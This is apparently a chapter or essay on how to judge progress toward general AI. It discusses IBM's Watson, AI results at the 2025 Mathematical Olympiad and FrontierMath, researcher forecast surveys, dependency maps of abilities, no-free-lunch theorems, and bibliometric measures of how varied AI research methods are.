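David Ferrucci's team at IBM described the design before the match, in *Building Watson* (2010). The program first worked out what type of answer the clue called for, such as a city or a poet. It ran many searches over a stored collection of text, without using the internet, and produced many candidate answers. It then looked for passages that supported each candidate and scored them by many separate methods, such as checking whether the dates fitted or whether the candidate was the right type of thing. It combined the scores into a single confidence level, using weights learned from old *Jeopardy!*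 questions, and pressed the buzzer only if that level was high enough.

Watson made one mistake that a human quiz champion wouldn't have made, and it shows how much Watson's processing differs from a person's understanding. Under the heading "U.S. Cities", a clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, with low confidence, because it gave the heading little weight among many other considerations.

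Watson was broader than Deep Blue because it handled questions on almost any subject, but it depended heavily on the form of the quiz. Each clue had one short correct answer that was nearly always in some reference text, and IBM had thousands of past clues and answers to train it on.

IBM nevertheless promoted Watson as widely applicable before it had played *Jeopardy!*. Andrew Ng's letter *AGI Progress Report* quotes a 2011 video in which the company promised a system that could "be applied to all sorts of applications in the world". An IBM executive claimed that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the company claimed on its website that Watson understood context and nuance in seven languages. Mitchell treats these as examples of what Drew McDermott, in 1976, called wishful mnemonics: names, such as "UNDERSTAND", that programmers give to parts of a program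 based on what they hope the program does. If we say that a program reads, we easily assume it can do the other things a reader can, such as noticing that a text is out of date or doesn't apply to the patient.

Medicine became Watson's main test. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based system for advising on cancer treatment, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, specialists had found some recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, unsafe or incorrect. IBM had trained that product largely on hypothetical cases written by doctors at one New York hospital. In 2022 IBM sold much of its health business to an investment firm.

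A commercial failure doesn't prove that a technique lacks generality. MD Anderson also changed its patient-records system during the project, which would have caused trouble for any software. But choosing a treatment differs from a quiz in ways one would expect to matter: often no text contains the right answer, specialists disagree about it, and there is no large stock of solved cases in a standard form. Each new use of Watson needed a lot of new work by experts, which is good evidence that its victory depended on the work experts had done for the quiz.

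It was therefore fair to think less of Watson, because IBM itself had predicted that the system would transfer to other work, and that prediction mostly failed. Ng argues that people overestimated Watson and later AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and he warns against doing the same with language models. He compares their superhuman abilities to a calculator's, and thought that a year of exciting progress might be part of a process lasting 50 or 100 years. His warning was sensible when language models were notorious for shallow reasoning, but he took it further than the example of Watson supports, because each technique has to be checked to see whether it resembles Watson's.

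### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school pupils have nine hours over two days to write full proofs for six new problems, each worth seven points. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer could check, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

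In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini each scored 35, which was enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The gain of seven points over 2024 was modest, but the 2024 systems could do only mathematics, while the 2025 models came out of work on systems that also write prose and computer code. By the reasoning in the table above, the later result should count for much more.

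The two companies' results differ in how well outsiders verified them. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's proofs and published the proofs for others to check. Since readers can check a written proof themselves, there is little doubt that both sets of solutions are correct.

It is much harder to verify how general the models were. Google said it had given its model extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of high-quality solutions, and some general hints about approaching Olympiad problems. This required some engineering, though less than AlphaProof did. OpenAI's researchers said they had used general-purpose training methods rather than ones specific to the contest. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could examine the training, and neither model was publicly available at the time.

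FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tests more advanced mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, to resemble research. When the tier appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become so easy for the best models that it could no longer distinguish between them.

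These two percentages come from different sets of problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) corrected errors that had affected 42% of the problems in the whole benchmark, and it has 43 problems in the top tier. The errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty too, every correct answer to a faulty problem was marked wrong, and the model was equally good at faulty and sound problems, its true score would have been about 9%.

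FrontierMath scores also call for some caution. A computer marks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct answer reached by an unsound argument, which an Olympiad grader would catch. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, although Epoch withheld some, so OpenAI's scores are less independent than they look. That access is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because a general model had already done well on Olympiad problems, which are new each year.

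There is some evidence of transfer. In August 2025 OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose reasoning models in an online section of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. They reached a gold-medal score, and OpenAI said it had trained none of them specially for the event. But in programming contests, as in mathematics, answers are quick and easy to check. Companies train these models by rewarding correct answers, so such tasks suit them somewhat as chess suited fast search. The results are strong evidence of an ability that covers many tasks of this kind, but weaker evidence about running a project or judging a job applicant, where the right answer may take years to become clear, if it ever does.

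In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how abruptly AI progress would come, published their probabilities that an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%, so the medal was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. A likelihood ratio of two would raise a 20% belief in Yudkowsky's view to 33%, which is a real but not decisive change. The medal is evidence about the speed of progress, and not directly about its generality.

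### What researchers expected

In surveys, AI researchers seem to connect single tasks with general AI only loosely. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, and on average they expected 20 of them within ten years. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave at least even odds that 33 of the tasks would become feasible within ten years, including folding laundry and writing a song that listeners would take for Taylor Swift's. Yet they gave even odds for general AI only by 2047. Since they expected most of the tasks to become feasible long before general AI, they can't have regarded most of those tasks as signs that it had nearly arrived.

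Researchers' forecasts for tasks and for general AI don't reliably move together. In the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers expected several near-term milestones earlier than they had in 2016, while those who had answered both surveys moved their date for general AI from 2062 to 2076. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts later for 15 of 18 tasks but earlier for general AI, from 2061 to 2047. From 2022 to 2023, both sets of forecasts moved earlier, by one year on average for tasks and by thirteen years for general AI.

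Each of these changes is weak evidence on its own. The shift to 2076 wasn't statistically significant, and different people answered in different years. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, researchers asked for the year by which general AI would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in fixed years implied 34. Still, if researchers saw the tasks as successive steps toward general AI, we would expect their forecasts for the tasks and for general AI to move in the same direction more often than they did.

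Grace and colleagues also tried to build a general forecast out of narrow ones. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they began working in it, and extended the trend. The median area would reach human level in 19 years. They point out that this figure has no clear relationship to general AI, since nobody knows what share of areas must reach human level first. Some areas, such as reinforcement learning, are also methods, and one successful method might make the others unnecessary.

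The newest survey in the series took place in December 2024, before the mathematics results, and appeared in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the predicted date for machines that do every task moved to 2042, and the predicted date for the automation of all occupations moved to 2098. The 1,580 respondents probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

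Forecasting contests over shorter periods give a more direct test. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, and that the forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show that the 2030 date is about right too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though not significantly. People who agree on next year's scores may still disagree entirely about what such scores lead to. If both sides predict the same scores, then seeing those scores arrive on schedule has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and doesn't show which side is right.

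### Choosing milestones by what depends on them

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, object that surveys of this sort give dates without reasons, and so don't show why experts disagree or which early signs to look for. They propose choosing milestones based on what each would make possible, and call these warning signs "canaries" after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

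In this method, experts first list the abilities that some future development would require. They then draw a map with an arrow from each ability to the others that depend on it. Finally, they look for abilities with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks, which are abilities that every route to some important later ability passes through. Progress on one of these should make progress on many others more likely, which is the premise that an argument from a single task usually lacks.

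To illustrate this for general AI, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines had named the main limitations of machine learning. They picked out three candidates. The first is forming abstract representations whose parts can be separated and recombined, as a variable in algebra can stand for any number. The second is flexible memory, which stores knowledge, reuses it and revises it when new information arrives. The third is positing unobservables, or reasoning about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map without a panel of experts, and they describe it as far from definitive.

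Mathematics gives a partial check, because on their map mathematical reasoning depends on the abstract representations. Models have since become very good at mathematics. Either they acquired such representations, or they can do mathematics without them and the arrow on the map is wrong. We can't tell which from test scores alone. The difference matters a lot because, on the map, the same representations also support grammar, concept formation and flexible memory. A canary of this kind is hard to observe, because somebody has to study how a network works inside to find out whether it has a certain kind of representation.

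A map of how abilities depend on one another in people may not hold for machines. Such a map would probably have put planning before winning at chess, but machines came to win by another route. An ability is a bottleneck only if there is no way around it, and experts have to judge this before anybody has looked for one. Cremer and Whittlestone accept that such maps will need revision. They recommend a low threshold for calling something a canary, because watching a false alarm does less harm than missing a real one. They also warn that a good map could show researchers what to work on, and so speed up the developments it was meant to warn of. Even so, an uncertain map has an advantage over a bare list of milestones, because it gives a reason for each milestone that later evidence can contradict.

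### When a milestone is informative

A milestone is more informative if somebody names it in advance, in enough detail that people can't argue afterwards about whether a machine has reached it. This keeps enthusiasts from picking out only the successes and sceptics from changing the standard. But it isn't sufficient, since Simon and Newell named the chess championship 40 years before a machine won it, and the victory was still nearly uninformative.

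The definition therefore needs to restrict how the machine may succeed. Grace and colleagues asked when a machine would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. They mention that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A program could beat the best players through enormous amounts of practice, but it would need a much better way of learning to do so within this limit.

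Naming a target in advance invites people to build something for that target alone. Examinations address this by announcing the subject but keeping the questions secret. The Olympiad does this every year, which is one reason the 2025 results are stronger evidence than a score on problems that have long been available. Secret questions don't stop a company from training heavily on the subject as a whole, so we also need to know how much of the work that went into the system would have to be redone for a different task. Deep Blue would have needed nearly all of it redone, and Watson a large part. The mathematics models appear to need much less, though the evidence for this is mainly what the companies have said about their own training.

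The best evidence is transfer, where the same system succeeds, without further training, at tasks its builders didn't prepare it for. Those tasks should differ from the original in ways that might matter. A mathematics model that also wins programming contests has passed a fairly easy test of this kind. The evidence would be stronger if the model also did well at work that nobody can mark quickly and that people outside the company chose after the model was finished.

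## Whether a growing variety of methods is a sign of progress

For about its first three decades, AI research relied mainly on programs that manipulated symbols, such as the facts and rules of logic programming. By the 1990s researchers had a much wider choice of methods, and one could naturally infer progress from this even where no machine had reached a new milestone. We have to examine the premises of that inference because, unlike progress in chess, it can't be tested by a single match.

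### The methods that followed symbolic AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) traces the change to the failures of earlier programs. Many searched through combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grows explosively with the number of steps. With one rule of inference and five axioms, a program looking for a five-line proof has 3,125 sequences to check. For a 50-line proof it has about 9 × 10^34, which is too many for any computer. Small expert systems in the 1980s were of little use, and large ones were expensive to build and update. Symbolic programs were also brittle, in that one slightly wrong assumption could make them produce nonsense.

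The newer methods seemed likely to avoid this. A partly damaged neural network usually performs only a little worse, and a network can learn to tell things apart without anyone defining the categories in detail. Bostrom's example is a network that learned from sonar signals to distinguish submarines, mines and sea life more accurately than human experts. Simple neural networks had existed since the late 1950s, but they became much more useful once researchers could train networks of several layers with the backpropagation algorithm. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, creates new ones by mutating and recombining the old, discards the worst, and repeats this over thousands of generations. Bayesian networks record which facts bear directly on which others, so a program can calculate probabilities without going through every combination of facts.

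These methods look very different, but researchers came to see many of them as special cases of the same mathematics, which Bostrom counts as one of the period's main theoretical advances. Many neural networks, for example, perform maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the settings that would make the observed data most probable. This places them in a large class of algorithms that learn to classify things from examples, and researchers can compare them directly with the others in that class. Genetic algorithms are a form of hill climbing, in which a program repeatedly makes small changes to a solution and mostly keeps the ones that improve it.

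Bostrom goes further and describes all of AI as a search for shortcuts to a single ideal, the perfect Bayesian agent. This agent starts by assigning a probability to every way the world might be, giving simpler worlds higher probabilities. When it observes something, it sets the probability of every world the observation rules out to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. For each possible action, it calculates how good the results would be on average, weighting each possible world by its probability, and it takes the action with the highest average. It would learn and act this way in every subject.

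Nobody can build the perfect Bayesian agent. A screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each either on or off, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and the agent would need a probability for each one. There are more of these states than computations we expect ever to take place in the observable universe. Real methods approximate the ideal by giving up some accuracy or generality.

### The argument from variety

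The argument that more methods bring general AI nearer can take this form:

1. General intelligence needs many different mechanisms.
2. Each new method supplies one of them.
3. Researchers will be able to combine the mechanisms once they have them.
4. So each new method brings general AI nearer.

This argument treats each method as only one part of a machine, and a machine with nine of the ten parts it needs may not work at all. It differs from the lottery-ticket argument, in which a single method could succeed on its own and having more methods improves the chance that one of them is the right one.

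Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and two colleagues made perhaps the fullest case for using many methods in *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (Minsky, Singh and Sloman, 2004). They were convinced that no single method would ever turn out to be best, and that powerful AI systems would draw on a diverse array of them. A chart of Minsky's matched methods to problems by how many causes there were and how much each one mattered. Statistics suits deciding whether a patch of an image shows skin or cloud, because thousands of pixels each provide a little evidence. Logic suits checking a computer program, because one wrong bit can change the whole result.

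Minsky and Sloman favoured a design in which a machine has many "ways to think", and components called critics detect when one of them is failing and switch to another. Suppose the machine is building a tower of toy blocks and can't reach the one it needs. It switches from reasoning about distances to reasoning about people, and asks a companion to pass the block. This is a good reason to want variety, since a machine with only one method has no alternative when that method fails.

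Jeff Clune, a machine learning researcher, thinks most of his colleagues are following a similar plan without saying so. Clune (2019) calls it the manual approach in *AI-GAs*. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, then work out how to assemble them. Most papers introduce or refine a single block. His list of candidate blocks, which he calls very partial, has nearly 60 entries, from techniques for training neural networks to planning, causal reasoning and "theory of mind", the ability to understand what others think.

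In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objects to imagining advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. He proposes that general capability could instead come from a large collection of AI services, each performing bounded tasks, much as an economy can make almost anything although no single firm can. Services are easier to combine because they can work side by side without sharing a design. But the collection can do only the tasks people have built services for, unless one service can develop others as new tasks come up. Drexler includes such a service, and most of the collection's generality comes from it. Having many other services is therefore little evidence that this one will be developed soon.

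Others recommend variety because they think the field has too little of it. David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy in San Diego, complained in a 2023 interview with the science writer Bennie Mols that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, "crowds everything else out". Danks thinks deep learning works well when researchers can measure what matters and define success, but is bad at symbolic reasoning, planning, and settling conflicts between parties with different values. He wants public funders to support the work that companies neglect.

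Danks found ChatGPT bad at drawing inferences and constructing arguments, but two years later models built on deep learning wrote proofs that earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. A method's current weakness at a task is therefore poor evidence that the task needs a different method. Danks's point about values remains more convincing, because it is still hard to say what numerical score a trustworthy decision should get.

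### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some writers use the no-free-lunch theorems to support the premise that intelligence needs many mechanisms. These theorems from the 1990s show, roughly, that no learning or search method is better than any other when we average performance over all possible problems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses them against definitions of AGI that claim true generality, and *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) uses them to argue for designing algorithms for particular classes of problem.

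*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) contains a simple, exact version for learning. Suppose a function gives each of *n* inputs one of *k* possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for *m* inputs and must predict the rest. Exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, each of the *k* outputs is correct in exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of those functions, so any prediction is right in one out of every *k* of them. If all functions are equally likely, every learner is therefore equally accurate, on average, on unseen inputs.

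For example, there are 16 functions that assign an output of 0 or 1 to each of four inputs. If the first two outputs are both 1, four of those functions remain possible. One learner predicts that the last two outputs will match the first two and so will both be 1, while another predicts the opposite, that both will be 0.

| True outputs for the last two inputs | Correct predictions by "more of the same" | Correct predictions by "the opposite" |
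|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

A similar theorem covers search, where a program tests points one at a time to find a good one. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Igel and Toussaint, 2003) states it for finite sets of points and values. If two algorithms never test the same point twice, then for any number of tests and any way of scoring the values found, both achieve any given score on the same number of functions.

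Both results depend on giving every function equal weight. Suppose instead that each output in the example has a 90% chance of repeating the one before it. "More of the same" then gets an average of 1.72 out of two predictions right, and "the opposite" gets 0.28. Real problems usually have regularities like this. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and so do temperatures on consecutive days.

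Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when all search algorithms perform equally well on average. If all the functions in a set are equally likely, this happens only if shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always produces another function in the set. With four inputs and two outputs, 31 of the 65,535 possible sets meet this condition. A set of practical problems is unlikely to meet it. Even a limit on how sharply values can change between neighbouring inputs breaks it, because shuffling can put very different values next to each other.

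David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, calls the equal weighting a tool for proving other results and says that nobody should take the theorems as an argument for it (Wolpert 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). But he also warns that knowing real problems are not all equally likely doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. For that, we need some reason to think that a particular algorithm suits the problems we have.

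Even if every function were equally likely, the theorem would not show that variety helps. A machine with twenty methods could set aside some of its data and use whichever method predicts that data best, a procedure known as cross-validation. But the machine as a whole is also a learner, so the theorem applies to it too. Wolpert compares it with a machine that deliberately uses the method that did worst on the data set aside, and over all possible functions the two perform equally well. Twenty methods are then no better than one method or guessing. Anyone who thinks that variety helps must already believe that real problems have structure, and in that case a single method might be able to exploit it.

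### Whether one method can cover many tasks

How much one method can do depends on what the world is like, and some of the evidence is surprisingly favourable to single methods. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data almost never have a short program, since at most one random string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are far more compressible, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks have a matching preference for simple patterns, whatever the subject.

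Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, including records used to predict airline delays, into images in which each pixel stood for one item of information. They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, on these images. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the researchers could mathematically guarantee much of the networks' accuracy on new cases. The result shows that a method can work well outside the field it came from, but not that it is the best method there. Predicting a column in a table is also very different from planning a project.

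The recent history of machine learning gives broader evidence that progress can reduce the variety of methods. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes how researchers moved from features designed by hand to separate kinds of neural network for images, sequences and tables, and then to "transformers for everything". The transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, took over tasks that had each had their own method. One large language model, trained only to continue text, could forecast series of measurements about as well as models built for that purpose.

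We can't conclude that one method is enough for everything. *The Relativity of AGI* is right that any claim to general learning assumes some range of tasks, stated or not. Transformers may suit tasks with plenty of data and fit badly with others. Bostrom's ideal agent, which has unlimited computing power, would need only one way of learning and choosing, at least if its starting probabilities were sensible. Real machines have to take shortcuts, and a shortcut that saves a lot of work on one kind of problem may be useless on another. So general intelligence may need many mechanisms, but if it does, that is because computers are limited, and the number could change as they become faster.

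### Missing parts and how to combine them

Even if each new method supplies a needed mechanism, judging progress requires knowing how many are needed, a question Clune himself raises. His list of nearly 60 building blocks would represent a lot of progress if it were almost complete, but only a small start if a general AI needed 6,000. The economist Robin Hanson expects the number of tools needed to be very large, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

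New methods also often do the same job as existing ones. Decision trees, support vector machines and many neural networks all learn to sort examples into categories, so another such method adds to the count without adding a new mechanism. Bostrom notes that these methods still differ in how much time and memory they need, what they assume about the data, and how easily a person can follow what they are doing. These differences matter a lot to an engineer with a particular problem, but they don't give a classifier the ability to plan.

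Somebody then has to combine the parts, and Clune gives three reasons to expect this to be extremely hard. There are many ways to combine them, a part that works well with some others may work badly with the rest, and a machine made of dozens of complicated parts is difficult to debug. The successful attempts he mentions combined about six to thirteen parts. Thirteen parts form 78 pairs that could interfere, while 60 parts form 1,770. He adds that scientific careers reward small teams that publish a few papers a year, whereas assembling a mind might take something like the Apollo programme.

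A related difficulty came up at the symposium that Minsky and colleagues report on. The participants broadly agreed on the overall design, but Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum pointed out that it was still unclear what its components would be. The critics, the components that switch between methods, are a particular problem because they need a great deal of knowledge about where each method works and how it fails, including on problems nobody has seen before. That is a large part of what we mean by general intelligence. As with the development of new services in Drexler's proposal, one component has to handle the hardest part of the problem, and having many other methods doesn't provide that component.

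Combining methods can also succeed without producing much generality. Watson merged the results of many scoring methods, but its builders had tuned both the methods and their combination for the quiz.

Clune doubts that people will assemble the building blocks at all. In computer vision, researchers first tried to program everything by hand. They then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they let neural networks learn the whole task, which worked better. He expects the design of learning systems to follow the same path, with an "AI-generating algorithm" discovering the building blocks and how they fit together. His best evidence that this is possible is evolution, a simple process that produced the human mind, though with an enormous amount of computation that nobody can reproduce. He thinks this approach is somewhat more likely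 than the manual one to succeed first. If he is right, the number of methods people have invented is a poor measure of how near general AI is, because the algorithm would find its own.

### A varied field that is still far from general AI

The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt writes that the AI ecosystem "has never been more varied and vibrant", but he denies that this brings general AI close and thinks it is unlikely to arrive any time soon. His book *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022) traces the field's history from logic and expert systems to insect-like robots and deep learning. He stresses that recent work isn't all deep learning. During the pandemic, for example, researchers used simulations of many interacting agents to predict the effects of public health measures, and searched maps of drug and biochemical pathways for existing medicines that might help.

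Shadbolt's title comes from Darwin, and the comparison with evolution explains how he can hold both views. New kinds of narrow AI multiply as species do, by filling niches, and each is good at its own task. An island can gain a hundred species of beetle, each specialised for a different plant, without any of them being able to live on all the plants. Shadbolt names two obstacles that more kinds of narrow AI don't remove. Skill at one task is hard to transfer to another that is not closely related. The other obstacle, which he considers the largest, is that AI systems have very little contact with the world they are supposed to reason about.

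Shadbolt wrote before ChatGPT, and transfer between tasks has since improved more than he led readers to expect. The same general-purpose models now write, program and do mathematics. This weakens his forecast but supports his view that variety and generality are separate, because the improvement came mostly from developing one family of methods rather than from adding new families.

Shadbolt found the field more varied than ever, and a year later Danks found it not varied enough. Both may be right, because Shadbolt was describing how many kinds of method are in use, while Danks was worried about how much of the effort goes into one of them. A field can have fifty methods and still put nearly all its effort into one, so whether variety has grown depends partly on how one measures it.

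### When variety is a bad sign

Having many methods can also mean that none of them works well. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that rival approaches are typical of a science that hasn't matured yet or is in crisis. An immature science lacks a shared paradigm, a body of accepted achievements that shows its members which problems to work on and how. Before Newton, for example, several schools of optics disagreed about what light was, and each explained some of the observations better than others. Kuhn thought that competing versions of a theory also multiply when an established paradigm is failing.

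AI around 1990 fits this description rather well. Symbolic methods had disappointed their funders, and several alternatives appeared at about the same time. Even in 2004, Minsky and colleagues admitted that an outsider might see the field as chaotic, with the supporters of each technique expecting it to replace most of the others. We would expect many methods whether researchers were steadily collecting the parts of a mind or had no idea what would work and were trying everything. The likelihood ratio of the variety is therefore close to 1, and possibly below it.

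Bostrom's example from astronomy shows that a growing collection of methods can be a misleading sign of progress. For centuries, astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe improved their predictions by adding epicycles, small circles superimposed on the planets' main orbits. Copernicus then put the Sun at the centre, and after Kepler refined this simpler system, it gave better predictions than the old one. Bostrom concludes that a simple mechanism may exist even where the best known one is complicated, though he thinks it is probably more common for a problem to turn out harder than it looks.

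A lack of variety isn't necessarily a good sign either. Researchers may settle on one method because it works on many kinds of problems, or only because it is easy to improve and rewarding to work on, as brute-force search was in chess.

A variety of methods is better evidence of progress when the methods solve different problems than when they compete to solve the same one. If neural networks recognise objects, a planner chooses routes and logic checks the results, the variety reflects things that machines can do. But when there are ten remedies for the same cold, probably none of them works, and ten attempts at the same unsolved problem in AI likewise mostly show that the problem is hard.

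### What a count of methods needs

Suppose that general intelligence required ten abilities, and that one field had twelve methods that together provided three of them, while another had four methods that provided eight. Counting methods would put the first field ahead, although the second is closer to general intelligence. At minimum, a count needs to be accompanied by a record of which problems each method solves that the others don't. It also needs some account of which abilities are still missing and how hard they are to supply, since the last two might take longer than the first eight did.

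A count of methods also needs evidence that the methods work together. Researchers could combine several in a single system, try it on tasks they hadn't prepared it for, and then remove one method at a time. If removing the planner makes the system fail only at tasks that need planning, the planner supplies a distinct ability. If nothing changes, the planner added nothing to the system. Clune observes that even the successful combinations he knew of couldn't establish what each part contributed. Without such tests, a longer list of methods gives researchers more to try but is weak evidence that they have nearly enough for general AI.

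## How varied AI research has been, by measurement

Measurement could settle part of the disagreement between Shadbolt and Danks, but only after somebody defines what would count as more variety. Ecologists have had to define variety for species and economists for industries, and their measures also work for research methods.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Diversity has three components. Variety is the number of different methods in use, balance is how evenly researchers divide their work among them, and disparity is how much the methods differ from one another.

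A common measure combines variety and balance. It squares each method's share of the work, adds up the squares and subtracts the total from one:

*diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)*

Diversity is the chance that two papers picked at random use different methods, calculated as 1 minus the sum of the squares of each method's share. If three methods have equal shares, each square is 1/9, the squares add up to 1/3, and diversity is 0.67. If one method has 90% of the work and the other two have 5% each, the squares are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and diversity is 0.19. A count of methods would be three in both cases.

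This measure treats any two methods as equally different, so splitting one method into two with separate names raises it. The Rao-Stirling index corrects for this by assigning each pair of methods a distance, here from 0 for identical methods to 1 for methods with nothing in common. It multiplies each pair's distance by the two methods' shares, adds the results for all pairs, and doubles the total because either method in a pair could be drawn first.

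Suppose the three methods are transformers, convolutional networks and logic programming. The two kinds of neural network learn from examples in much the same way, so we might place them 0.2 apart and logic programming 1 away from both.

| Transformers | Convolutional networks | Logic programming | Diversity without distance | Diversity with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
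| 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The middle two rows have the same three shares, but the field that mostly uses transformers is less diverse because half of its remaining work is on a similar method. The field in the last row has only two methods, yet it is slightly more diverse than the field in the first row, where two thirds of the work is on neural networks. A field can therefore gain a method and become less diverse.

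Weitzman's measure does not use shares. It joins the most similar methods first, as in a family tree, and adds up the distances at which they join. In the example, the two kinds of network join at 0.2 and logic programming joins them at 1, so the total is 1.2 in each of the first three rows. It would still be 1.2 if only one researcher in a thousand used logic programming. The measure is therefore a reasonable guide to how many substantially different methods a field still uses, though a poor one to what most researchers are doing.

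### A measurement from 1.84 million papers

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied measures of all three kinds to papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. They downloaded the 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020. To find those about AI, they began with four of the site's categories, which contained about 89,000 papers, and picked out terms that were unusually common there. They then searched the other categories for papers that used those terms heavily, so a medical paper that applied machine learning would count. Of the AI papers they found, 94% appeared after 2012.

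There were too many papers to label by hand, so Klinger and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. It found 750 of these groups, or topics. One contained "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare", and another contained terms from a branch of statistics. The researchers removed 193 topics, mostly strings of academic filler, and treated each paper as a mixture of the rest. They counted two topics as close if the same papers often contained both.

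On the measures that account for shares, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure grew earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. One version of it fell in 2020, perhaps only because the data didn't cover the whole year. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, with a different topic model, and with a sample of 1,000 papers from each year, so that the large number of recent papers couldn't dominate the result. They mostly found the same rise followed by stagnation, and in some cases a decline.

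On most of these measures, the field was still more diverse in 2020 than in 2012, so "narrowing" is a strong word for this. Diversity also grew fastest while deep learning was taking off, and we would expect the opposite if deep learning was driving out other methods.

### Why topics are a poor stand-in for methods

The topics include methods, such as recurrent neural networks and particle swarm optimisation (a search method loosely modelled on flocks of birds), but also subjects such as epidemics, education and law. This mostly resolves the puzzle. If a hospital uses a neural network to read scans and an advertiser uses one to predict clicks, the topic model counts these as two topics, although the method is the same. Measured diversity could therefore go up even if every AI researcher switched to neural networks, provided they applied them to more and more subjects.

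Changes in particular topics are more informative about methods. Topics typical of arXiv's general AI category, which leans towards symbolic techniques, lost share, and statistical techniques outside deep learning lost a little. Computer vision and language, where deep learning had its early successes, grew rapidly. But categories can also mislead. The share of topics from the category for neural and evolutionary computing fell while neural networks were spreading everywhere, probably because researchers were developing them within vision and language. The Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, described on its blog an event where Danks showed a chart that he said also underestimated the dominance of neural networks. Most likely, AI research came to cover more subjects while relying more heavily on one family of methods.

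A topic's share of papers can also fall while work on it grows. If the number of papers on logic programming doubles while the whole field grows tenfold, logic programming's share falls to a fifth of what it was. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this kind may underestimate the range of ideas that a growing field explores. They also acknowledge that some diversity may be useless, for example if academics stay with old techniques because they lack the skills or computers to use new ones. Their data end in 2020, so they can't be used to measure how much the field changed after ChatGPT made large language models the centre of attention.

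### Companies and universities

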